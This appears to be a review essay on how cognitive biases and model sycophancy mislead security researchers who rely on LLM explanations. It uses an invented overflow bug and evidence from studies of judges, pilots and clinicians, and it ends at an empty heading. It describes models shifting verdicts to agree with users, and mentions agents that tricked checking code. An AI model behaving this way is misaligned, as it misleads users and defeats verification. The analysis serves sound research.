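# Anchoring, sycophancy and automation bias among expert security researchers using AI

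## How model explanations can mislead a vulnerability researcher

A vulnerability researcher looks for mistakes in software that let an outsider crash a program, read its memory or take control of it. Sometimes the researcher has the source code, but often only the compiled program. The researcher then has to reverse engineer it, which means working out what it does from its machine code, usually with a decompiler that translates the machine code into something resembling C. In the last few years, researchers have handed part of this reading to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model can explain an unfamiliar function in a few fluent sentences, and the explanation is often right. This section examines what happens when the explanation is fluent but wrong, and whether long experience helps the researcher reading it.

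### Where models enter the work

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, watched 16 experienced reverse engineers re-create a recent job on screen. All of them worked in roughly the same three phases. They began with an overview, mostly by listing the program's text strings and system functions. Then they scanned selected parts for patterns they knew from earlier programs and used these to form hypotheses. For example, someone who sees a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, might suspect an overflow. Finally, they tested their hypotheses with small experiments. Thirteen of the 16 ran the program under chosen conditions to see whether it behaved as they expected, then used the results to improve their hypotheses and went back to scanning.

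Researchers rule out some hypotheses while scanning the program, before running any experiment. One participant suspected that a program could read memory it had never written. He followed every path through the function, found that each one either wrote the value or made the program exit, and dropped the idea. If researchers can't rule out a hypothesis this way, they usually prove it with an input that triggers the flaw.

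*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 people who had used models for reverse engineering. The most common use was summarising what a function does (63.7%). Fewer had models identify known algorithms (28.8%), rename variables (28.1%) or rename functions (23.3%), and only 17.1% asked them to find vulnerabilities. The answers date from 2024 and 2025, so the shares have probably changed since. Still, they suggest that the typical researcher reads the model's description of the code while scanning, before forming their own hypothesis. Renaming has the same effect but is harder to notice, because anyone who reads a call to a function that a model has named `validate_range` absorbs a claim about what it does.

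Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, graded the evidence published up to 7 November 2026. They concluded that agents (models that run tools and choose their own next steps) find and confirm flaws in real software unaided, with about as few false reports as a human expert, and that freely downloadable models reached this level in October. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, tested the narrower skill of understanding a compiled program by comparing nine models with top human reverse engineers on two small programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored at most one point below the humans on a seven-point scale.

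So the model in this story is capable, but the figures on real software describe the flaws that systems reported. Lbath and colleagues chose that measure because anyone can check a reported flaw, whereas nobody knows which flaws a system has missed. The figures therefore don't measure how often the answer "this function is safe" is correct. Even for reported flaws, the confirmed share varies widely by setting, from about 5% of the reports that the file-transfer tool curl received in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL.

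### A bounds check that is not enough

Suppose a researcher is examining the software inside a network device and comes to the function that stores one piece of an uploaded file. (The function is an invention for this purpose, though the mistake in it is a textbook one.)

```c
#define BUF_SIZE 4096

int write_chunk(uint8_t *buf, uint32_t offset,
                const uint8_t *data, uint32_t len)
{
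    if (offset + len > BUF_SIZE)
        return -1;
    memcpy(buf + offset, data, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The buffer `buf` has room for 4,096 bytes. A network message supplies `offset`, the position to write at, and `len`, the number of bytes to write. The `if` line appears to reject any write that would run past the end.

The check doesn't keep the copy inside the buffer, because the offset and length are 32-bit unsigned integers and any sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps around to zero and continues from there. With an offset of 4,294,967,280 and a length of 32, the sum comes out as 16, so the check passes and `memcpy` tries to write 32 bytes far outside the buffer. On a 32-bit device the address wraps as well, so the copy begins 16 bytes before the buffer and overwrites whatever the program keeps there. A sound check would avoid the addition by rejecting any `len` above 4,096 and then any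 `offset` above 4,096 minus `len`.

Before reading the function closely, the researcher asks a model to explain it. The model answers, "Copies a chunk into the upload buffer after verifying that the write stays within bounds." This is her first account of the code, meaning the first explanation of it that she reads. It contains an assurance, which is a claim that code is safe or that a needed check is present. An alarm is the opposite, a claim that code is vulnerable or lacks a needed check.

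### Three biases in the person

Now she reads the code herself. She has just been told that there is a bounds check, so when she sees a comparison with `BUF_SIZE`, she takes it to be that check and moves on. This is anchoring, the pull of the first information received on later judgement, even when that information is wrong or irrelevant. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, adds that the anchor can also be a person's own first judgement, and that people do not "modify this anchor sufficiently in light of later information". In the classic demonstration, the anchor was a random number. People who first saw 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, and people who first saw 10 estimated 25%. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), an experiment on anchoring in code readers, describes anchoring as the bias that software engineering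 researchers investigate most often.

She is careful, so she also tests the check. The device rejects an offset of 0 with a length of 5,000 and an offset of 4,000 with a length of 200. It accepts an offset of 4,000 with a length of 96, which exactly fills the buffer. These results fit her belief, but they would be the same whether or not the addition was flawed, so they don't show whether the check is sound. Testing an enormous offset would, but hardly anyone tries that without already doubting the addition. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and weigh evidence so that it supports what one already believes. It can happen without a model, since a researcher who had only read the code and thought "fine, they check it" could have run the same three tests.

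Automation bias means relying on an automated aid in place of one's own checking, and it produces two sorts of mistake. Suppose the model had gone through 300 functions and listed 12 that deserved a look, and `write_chunk` was not on the list. If the researcher therefore never opens it, she makes an omission error: she misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Or suppose the model had raised an alarm about `write_chunk`, but for the wrong reason, claiming that some parts of the program pass in a buffer smaller than 4,096 bytes. She spends two days tracing every caller, and all of them allocate the full size. That is a commission error, acting on wrong advice from an aid. (She was in the right function the whole time, and the alarm still cost her two days without bringing her any closer to the real flaw.)

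Anchoring and omission errors are hard to separate in practice, since a reader who only glances at a line because of an assurance is somewhere between checking it badly and not checking it. A heavy workload makes omission more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of an automated system, with situations where other manual tasks compete for attention. A researcher with hundreds of functions still to read is in that situation.

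### One bias in the model

Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias are biases in the researcher, and the same wrong sentence in an old manual could trigger them. Sycophancy is a tendency in the model to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants. The researcher types "the `if` covers this, right?" and the model confirms that it does. A colleague asking about the same code types "I think this addition can wrap", and the model confirms that too. The colleague is right, but the model's agreement is only weak evidence of that.

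Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found five approaches. One gives the model a description of the user before the question. Another, which is closer to how people work, asks "Are you sure?" after the model answers. If the model then gives up a correct answer because the user objected, it has capitulated, and if it gives up a wrong one, it has corrected itself. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which has happened. Batzner and colleagues also reasonably object to the word "sycophancy", because it suggests flattery aimed at a person and none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive these answers. They would prefer a term such as "agreeableness bias". Under either name, the problem for a vulnerability researcher is that the model's answer depends on something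 other than the code.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, point out that sycophancy requires a user who has stated a belief. But a note that a senior security engineer wrote the function, or an earlier scan report that found nothing, can influence a model's verdict even when the user has given no opinion. Here, "framing" means any wording around the code that suggests an answer while the code stays the same.

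The four biases reinforce one another. The model's first explanation gives the researcher a belief. She chooses tests with that belief in mind, and they support it. She then asks the model to double-check, in words that reveal what she believes, and the model agrees. She now has an explanation, three test results and a second opinion, which feels like a lot of evidence, but almost all of it comes from one sentence that the model produced before she had read the code. This can happen just as easily when the model reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist. It also has more chances to happen as judging model output becomes a larger part of the work. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe that shift among programmers in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They observed 14 developers and classed 56.4% of their model-related actions as biased.

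### What a verdict is worth

How much the model's answer should have changed her view depends on the model's detection rate and false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of flawed functions that the model flags as vulnerable, and the false positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags. Dividing the detection rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is how many times more likely the alarm is if the flaw exists than if it does not.

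Suppose a hypothetical model has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Among 100 functions, of which 20 are flawed, it flags 16 of the flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8. Before the model flags a function, the odds that it is flawed are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Flagging multiplies those odds by 8, to 2 to 1, which matches the 16 flawed functions among the 24 flagged.

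An assurance has a likelihood ratio too. The model passes 20% of flawed functions and 90% of sound ones, so the ratio is 20/90, or about 0.22, and an assurance lowers the odds of a flaw from 1:4 to 1:18. That is useful, but 4 of the 76 functions that received an assurance are still flawed. If the researcher had good reason to suspect one of them and the odds started out even, there would still be an 18% chance of a flaw after the assurance.

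Now let her state her suspicion before she asks, and let the model lean towards agreeing:

| How she asks | Flawed functions flagged (of 20) | Sound functions flagged (of 80) | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 16 | 8 | 8 | 67% |
| "I think this one is vulnerable" | 19 | 48 | 1.6 | 28% |

An alarm now barely moves her from the 20% she started with, even though the detection rate has risen to 95%. If the model agreed every time, the ratio would be 1 and its agreement would give her no evidence. These numbers are made up, but Shahriar and colleagues did find that both rates rose together when they changed the context around fixed code.

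The last column is what Lbath and colleagues call precision. It depends on how many functions were flawed as well as on the model, so high precision on one project isn't enough to predict how often alarms will be correct on another.

### Who counts as an expert

Someone who has fixed a dozen integer overflow bugs might recognize at once that the first explanation is misleading. Whether experts in general would do so depends partly on who counts as an expert, which varies between studies.

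Years of experience and self-rated skill are easy to collect. Votipka and colleagues required at least three years of reverse engineering and a self-rating of at least three on a five-point scale. Basque and colleagues split 48 participants into experts and novices by their own description, then checked the labels and found that they matched differences in experience and performance. The experts reported six years of experience on average, compared with two for the novices, and scored 4.79 out of 8 on a task without a model, compared with 3.12. The gap is real but not enormous, and the average self-described expert still missed about 40% of the points.

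Measured skill avoids the self-description. Doria and colleagues picked their top human group by understanding rate, which is a participant's score divided by the minutes taken. Any such measure builds in a judgement about what skill is. This one rewards speed, and a person who stops to verify an explanation pays for it in minutes. A measure can also settle the question in advance: if a study defined skill as catching the flaws that a wrong explanation conceals, its skilled group would resist wrong explanations by definition. (Scores on unaided work, like the ones Basque and colleagues used for their check, avoid this.)

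None of these measures captures knowledge of the particular codebase. All 16 of Votipka's participants started without knowing their program's internal structure. A junior engineer who maintains the device in the example might know that `offset` arrives unfiltered from the network, while a researcher with twenty years' experience who first opened the program this morning would not.

Two studies of the same people can therefore reach different conclusions and both be correct. One might sort participants by years of experience and find that a wrong explanation hurts veterans as much as beginners, while the other sorts them by unaided score and finds that the top half resists it. Results also depend on the task and on whether the model wrongly called code safe or wrongly reported a vulnerability.

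There are three reasonable views on whether expertise protects researchers from wrong model explanations. The first is that it does, because someone who knows how bounds checks fail will notice when an explanation doesn't fit the code. The second is that wrong explanations mislead experts too, because anchoring and over-reliance are part of ordinary judgement and technical skill doesn't remove them. The third is that the task matters more than the person, because a wrong explanation does much more damage when no quick test can disprove it.

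## The case that expertise protects

The view that expertise protects rests on what the expert knows before the model answers. Suppose now that the researcher reading `write_chunk`, the upload function whose bounds check fails because a sum can wrap around, has spent years fixing such overflows. When she sees `offset + len`, she suspects an overflow, whatever the model says. If the model assures her that the write stays within bounds, she can compare that claim with her own estimate and, if they disagree, she knows which line to check.

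She also knows which of the model's claims matter. An explanation of a function might contain ten claims, most of which do little harm if wrong. She loses almost nothing if the model says a buffer holds uploads when it actually holds log entries. But if the claim about bounds is wrong, an outsider may be able to take over the device, so she spends her effort checking that claim.

Then she notices that the explanation doesn't fit the code. "Stays within bounds" is a claim about every offset and length the network can supply, and she knows the comparison doesn't hold for all of them. A beginner who reads the same code and explanation sees no conflict. Finally, the expert can run the function. She sends an offset large enough to make the sum wrap and watches where the bytes land, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation was.

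In *Insecure by design?*, a briefing paper on AI-assisted programming, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) write that experienced developers have the knowledge to spot insecure code and question an AI tool's suggestions, but that experience doesn't make anyone immune.

### Experts doing their own work

The broadest evidence for this view comes from outside security. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people who analysed data or made decisions with help from an AI system. Some of the studies found automation bias and others didn't, so Ziadeh and Knoche looked for what separated them. Their groups come out like this:

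| Participants and task | Studies | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on tasks in which they had no stake | 5 | Found |
| Domain experts, on tasks from outside their work | 2 | Found |
| Domain experts, on tasks from their own work | 3 | Found, but on much weaker evidence |
| Domain experts, on tasks from their own work | 4 | Little or none |

Ziadeh and Knoche write that nine studies found bias, but their list of nine contains one study twice, so it has only eight. Their groups contain ten such studies, including two that the list leaves out, and ten is probably the right number. Three of the fourteen studies in the groups, including both in the second row, are missing from the survey's table of reviewed studies.

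None of this reverses the pattern, which is very clear. But it may look clearer than it is, because Ziadeh and Knoche chose the dividing line after they knew the results, and nobody has pooled the data from these studies.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the experts had more than knowledge on their side. Ziadeh and Knoche themselves mostly explain the difference by effort. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and people who gain nothing from a task tend to do the minimum. That is an explanation from motive, and it would hold even if the experts knew nothing special. The second row fits it too: people with medical training still leaned on the AI when they had to label articles by topic, which was no part of their job. (It also fits the explanation from knowledge, because medical training may not help much with labelling.)

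Other evidence suggests that having a stake in the answer matters by itself. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of 192 everyday users, participants often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally and typically accepted the rest unchecked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

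A vulnerability researcher about to publish a finding has both expert knowledge and a stake in being right, so it hardly matters which of them protects her. It matters more for a veteran reading her two hundredth function of the day. She still has her knowledge but no particular reason to care about this function, so if stake was what protected the experts in those studies, she has lost most of the protection.

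Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI recommendation when they see it before forming a hypothesis, and decide more accurately when they form the hypothesis first. But in the survey by Basque and colleagues, the most common use of models in reverse engineering was to summarise functions. An expert who uses a model this way usually reads its account before forming her own. When she does, she still has her general knowledge of overflows, but she gives up her independent reading of the function.

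### What the expert studies measured

The original studies of experts doing tasks from their own work differ considerably, and some of them could not have detected automation bias in the strict sense. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) observed and interviewed ophthalmologists who used an AI support system. The survey counts this as weaker evidence of bias. The paper raised concerns about anchoring, and the clinicians recognised the danger, but interviews can't show how often a doctor followed wrong advice.

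Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four sepsis patients on screen, with an AI recommendation for three of them. The survey understandably counts this study as finding no bias. Seven clinicians relied on their own judgment in every decision. Twelve accepted only parts of the advice, for example using the recommended drug but changing the dose. Overall, the clinicians' choices matched the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% of the time when they couldn't. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound, which is roughly equivalent to a reverse engineer running the program.

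However, Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately picked moments when the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and they had no way to establish which was correct. A doctor who dismissed the AI's advice may have been wrong to do so. The study is decent evidence that experts hold on to their own judgement, but that protects them only when their judgement is better than the AI's.

### Call workers and a faulty risk score

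*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) draws on a record of which outputs of a risk-scoring tool were wrong. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether reports of neglect or abuse should be investigated. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from county records. For the cases with the highest risk of a child's removal from home, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

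Then a technical fault made some database queries return zeros where the records held other values, so the tool displayed wrong scores. Most were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both sets with the workers' decisions.

The workers did well when the displayed score was too low. When it was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases to investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Later outcomes mostly supported their decisions. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases in that range for services, compared with 15% of the others.

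Scores that were too high gave the workers more trouble. They treated most of these cases much as if the score were right, and showed clear resistance only in the top band. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to decline, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Some of the investigations in this second group were surely reasonable, since the score was only one thing the workers had to consider. So these experts avoided many omission errors but rather fewer commission errors.

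De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the good results. The workers could still use the call itself and the original records, where the data were correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Both reasons support the argument from independent knowledge. A worker who judged a case mainly from the call would depart from a bad score without having to notice that it was wrong.

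The comparison with vulnerability research is imperfect, though, because the tool displayed only a number, while a model gives the researcher an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that explanations could have either helped the workers find the fault or discouraged them from opening the records. They also left open whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well. The same doubt applies to anyone who learned reverse engineering with a model available.

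### How security experts recognised wrong output

Accounts from security are more directly relevant but less systematic. In May 2026, curl's security team received a report, based on an analysis with Claude Mythos Preview, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After investigating for some hours, the team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The team's knowledge of curl probably helped more than a superior understanding of memory errors.

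Running the code isn't enough either if nobody checks what the run proved. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk about the security company XBOW, describes an agent that seemed to confirm a flaw by retrieving a password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, the agent had read the password file on its own machine. To catch this error, someone has to check which machine the file came from.

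Sometimes the expert response is to suspend judgement. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) describes malware analysts who received a file together with a published article that supposedly analysed it. The file was clean. The article's wording "felt off" to them, possibly machine-written, but they reasonably treated that as a weak clue. They didn't rely on the article because it gave no file hash, a fingerprint that would have shown whether they had the same file. They never found out whether the article was wrong, so we can't count this as a caught error.

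Practitioners also describe such habits in surveys. In *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), practitioners describing how they verify model output mentioned security standards and other authoritative sources 18 times, cross-checks with other tools or models 17 times, and reproducing the flaw in isolation 17 times. These checks differ a lot in strength. A standard can define an overflow but can't establish whether `write_chunk` has one, and a second model adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

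### Errors that nobody noticed

In all these accounts, the experts questioned the output because something had caught their attention, which is also why they had a story to tell. Suppose a researcher reads 100 wrong explanations in a year, catches 40 and believes the other 60. She can describe only the 40 she caught, just as a colleague who caught 95 can describe only those 95. Both would be sincere, but neither could tell you her catch rate. Asking them to estimate it may not help much, because Glas and colleagues, citing earlier interviews, report that developers were more confident of catching mistakes in AI output than their performance justified.

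To measure the rate, somebody has to know about the errors independently of whether the expert noticed them. The recalculated scores in Allegheny County did this for the call workers. For a model, Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, did something similar. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, where the program could go on using a piece of memory after freeing it. Heelan then gave the relevant code to o3, at the time a new OpenAI model, 100 times. By Heelan's count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, saw no bug in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (These add up to 102, so at least one figure is slightly off.)

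Current models are much stronger, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment's design is still informative. Heelan could recognise the 66 runs as misses only because he already knew about the flaw. A researcher who didn't know about it and asked once would most likely have been told that the code was fine, and would have had no finding to report.

The same post describes a mistake by Heelan, whose proposed fix freed the memory and then immediately cleared the pointer to it. Heelan later realised, from an o3 report about a similar flaw, that a second connection could use the memory in the short gap between the two steps. Heelan had exploited exactly this property for an earlier bug but hadn't thought of it here. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw made the same mistake, while others avoided it. An expert who shares a model's mistake has no independent estimate to compare with the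 model's on that point, and will probably find the model's explanation convincing.

Defenders of expertise can reasonably reply that a program can check a model's answer even if nobody has noticed a problem with it. In a comment under the post, Heelan argues that a model can produce 99% nonsense without doing harm if some mechanism verifies its answers. Dolan-Gavitt shows how this works in practice. To test a claim that the agent can read protected files, the tester plants a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it, and accepts the claim only if the agent returns the string. To support a claim that it can run its own commands in a database, the agent must supply one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. Ordinary code then replays both requests and measures the difference.

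These checks apply to every claim, including those an expert would have believed. That matters because real flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt gives a medical example in which one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time. Only about 1% of the positive results are correct. Using checks of this kind, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities in publicly available software by the time of the talk, and about 650 more issues were waiting.

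Running the code can also expose a false assurance. Suppose a fuzzer, a program that feeds a target huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures, sends `write_chunk` full 4,096-byte chunks with offsets chosen at random from the whole 32-bit range. Only 4,096 of those offsets, about one in a million, make the sum wrap and pass the check. At 5,000 tries a second, the fuzzer would reach one in three or four minutes on average, and a memory checker would report the bad write even if nobody had doubted the addition.

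I think this reply succeeds for a large class of flaws, but it changes what protects the researcher.

The protection now comes from a habit of testing everything, and a less experienced person with the same fuzzer would get the same result. Expertise still matters when someone has to design the tests. Dolan-Gavitt lists three times when a model tricked the checking code, and two kinds of case that such code handles badly: behaviour that looks like a flaw but that the developers intended, and flaws in a program's rules about who may do what. Someone also has to decide to run the fuzzer on `write_chunk`, and a researcher who has accepted the model's assurance has little reason to.

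## The case that experts are misled too

Some people expect wrong explanations to mislead experts about as easily as anyone else. In their view, knowledge helps only when something prompts a person to use it, and a reassuring first explanation can remove that prompt. For example, a researcher who believes that `write_chunk` checks its bounds still understands integer overflow but isn't thinking about it.

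Most of the evidence comes from experiments outside security, which don't depend on anyone noticing an error. An experimenter gives two groups of professionals the same case but plants a different number or recommendation in each version. If the groups were assigned at random, a clear difference between their answers must come from what the experimenter planted. This holds even if the participants didn't notice the influence and nobody knows the right answer.

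### Estate agents and auditors

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour the same house and estimate its value. Some were given a high asking price and others a low one. Researchers often report such results as an anchoring index, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' average answers divided by the gap between the anchors (here, the asking prices). At 0% the asking price has no effect, and at 100% people adopt it. The index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while the agents denied it. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced higher figures, 67% for agents and 86% for students.

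But Orr and Guthrie point out in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* that an asking price often tells a buyer something about a house's market value, so an agent who gives it some weight may be acting sensibly. Giving weight to a model's explanation of a function may be sensible too, because the explanation is usually right. The agents' denial is more worrying than the 41%, because someone who doesn't know that a number has influenced her won't correct for it.

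Orr and Guthrie also describe a 1981 experiment by Joyce and Biddle, who asked one group of auditors whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies and another whether it occurred in more than 200. The auditors then gave their own estimates, which averaged 16.5 per 1,000 in the first group and 43.1 in the second. The anchoring index was only 14%, but the average estimate was still more than twice as high in the group given the higher anchor, even though the question was about the auditors' own field.

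### Judges and a random number

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether experts also follow an anchor that carries no information. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes how German judges and prosecutors, with 13 years of experience on average, read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then decided on a sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

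In the next experiment, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give a three or a nine. Most of them said afterwards that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it influenced their sentences anyway. (This experiment is famous as the one in which judges threw dice, but the people who threw them were junior lawyers.)

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pools this work with other legal experiments. In the experiment with the random demand, which had 39 participants, the two groups' sentences differed by 0.71 standard deviations. That is a sizeable effect, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to an enormous one. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier experiment in which a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded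 either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a difference of a little over a third of the gap between the two demands.

According to *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, expertise and experience did not reduce the anchoring effect. Englich writes that experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling more certain of their sentences, and that in a related experiment certainty was unrelated to how strongly the anchor influenced people. However, a sample of a few dozen people is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. Bystranowski and colleagues provide more informative, pooled results. Across experiments that compared high and low anchors, they put the effect at 0.84 standard deviations for legal professionals (including law students) and 0.94 for laypeople, a difference that could easily be chance.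 They also found signs that journals had published too many positive results, and correcting for this reduces the overall effect from 0.91 to 0.62.

The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, is partly evidence against this view. It pools 2,601 results from all fields and finds a large overall effect, about 0.83. But the effect appears to be smaller, or even absent, when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. A preprint of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports that knowledge also weakens anchoring, both in the pooled results and in a new experiment with 1,968 people.

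So the dice experiment is a poor guide to how strongly anchors usually work, and expertise probably makes some difference. In both house-price experiments and in the pooled legal results, anchors shifted experts' judgments somewhat less than other people's, but still by a lot.

### When the second opinion comes second

A vulnerability researcher who distrusts the model's account might ask a colleague to argue against it. Defence lawyers do this in court, and Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested how well it works. They gave defence lawyers the file of a rape case with a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months and asked what sentence they would propose. The lawyers who read the higher demand proposed longer sentences for their own client. None said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor, and they described their strategies in terms such as demanding the lowest possible sentence.

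The experimenters then gave each defence lawyer's proposal, along with the prosecutor's demand, to a second group of judges and prosecutors. The demand influenced their sentences too, mostly through its effect on the defence lawyer's proposal. The second group must have seen two parties disagreeing about the sentence, although the defence lawyer had already anchored on the prosecutor's demand.

Englich and Rost gave the defence either its three strongest arguments or its three weakest, as rated beforehand by experienced judges. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but the sentences they gave didn't reflect the difference. When the defence made its demand first, however, the size of the prosecutor's demand no longer had a measurable effect. The equivalent in code review would be to ask the colleague about `write_chunk` before showing her what the model wrote.

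### Pilots and a false fire warning

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator whose automation sometimes failed or gave false information. In one event, a message warned of an engine fire, and the pilots shut the engine down even though the other engine instruments looked normal. Later, they tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. A pilot with such a memory will sincerely report that she checked the warning, which is one more reason to be careful with experts' accounts of how they verify things.

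Mosier and Skitka also tested whether accountability helps, and found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This fits the idea that having a stake in the answer protects people if they feel that stake themselves. The finding is only a correlation, though, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

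In a 2010 review of this work and much that followed, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias occurs in both naive and expert users and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. I read "prevent" fairly literally, so training might still weaken the bias without eliminating it.

### Pathologists and a cell counter

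The most detailed recent measurement comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each participant looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time with an estimate from an AI system that detects and counts cells. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, none of which the researchers had planted.

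Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. Of the 560 estimates made with AI help, 67 had followed the AI across that threshold. In 29 of these, the AI corrected a mistake. In the other 38, the participant had been right without the AI and switched to the wrong side.

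Those 38 estimates are the 7% that the paper reports as its rate of automation bias. But the full set of 560 includes cases in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start, where nobody could have abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. The rate among people who were right and then received wrong advice must therefore be higher than 7%. However, some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency, because people give somewhat different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and nobody did a second round without the AI.

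The AI still helped on average, reducing the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. On the 25% question, however, switching towards the AI did slightly more harm than good, so an average improvement can hide worse results on the decision that matters.

Participants had only 10 seconds to judge half of the images. They abandoned a correct judgement equally often with and without the time limit (19 times each), but their resulting estimates were further off with it, by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

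More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0, where a participant ignored the AI, to 1, where the participant adopted its number. Their statistical model implies a score of about 0.65 for someone of average confidence with under five years in the field, and about 0.47 for someone with over 15. Only two participants had under five years, so the first figure is uncertain. This is evidence that expertise protects, but the score counts reliance on good advice as well as bad. A veteran who ignores half of all advice will avoid some wrong advice but also miss some help. To show that experience protects against wrong advice in particular, the researchers would need to find that veterans rejected wrong advice more than right advice, and by a wider margin than juniors did. Across the whole group, wrong estimates influenced participants less than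 accurate ones, but still had some influence.

The 7% rate isn't unusual. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which the pathology paper cites for comparison, found rates of 6% to 11% for the same kind of switch from right to wrong in other medical specialties. The pathology paper also mentions a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed. In medicine, then, experience seems to reduce reliance on decision aids, which is a more favorable result for expertise than the one for judges.

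### Doctors and a language model

Unlike a cell counter, a language model gives reasons for its answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when those reasons are wrong, in a randomised trial titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

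The comparison group also had the model's advice, but theirs was sound, so some of the gap may come from help that the first group didn't get. The first group might have done no better on those three cases without any advice. The trial also didn't record what each doctor thought before reading the recommendation, so we can't tell how many correct judgements they abandoned. With 22 doctors in each group, it was too small to settle whether senior doctors are better at resisting bad advice. But a course on critical evaluation didn't close the gap, which is roughly what Parasuraman and Manzey would have predicted.

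### Why knowledge might not help

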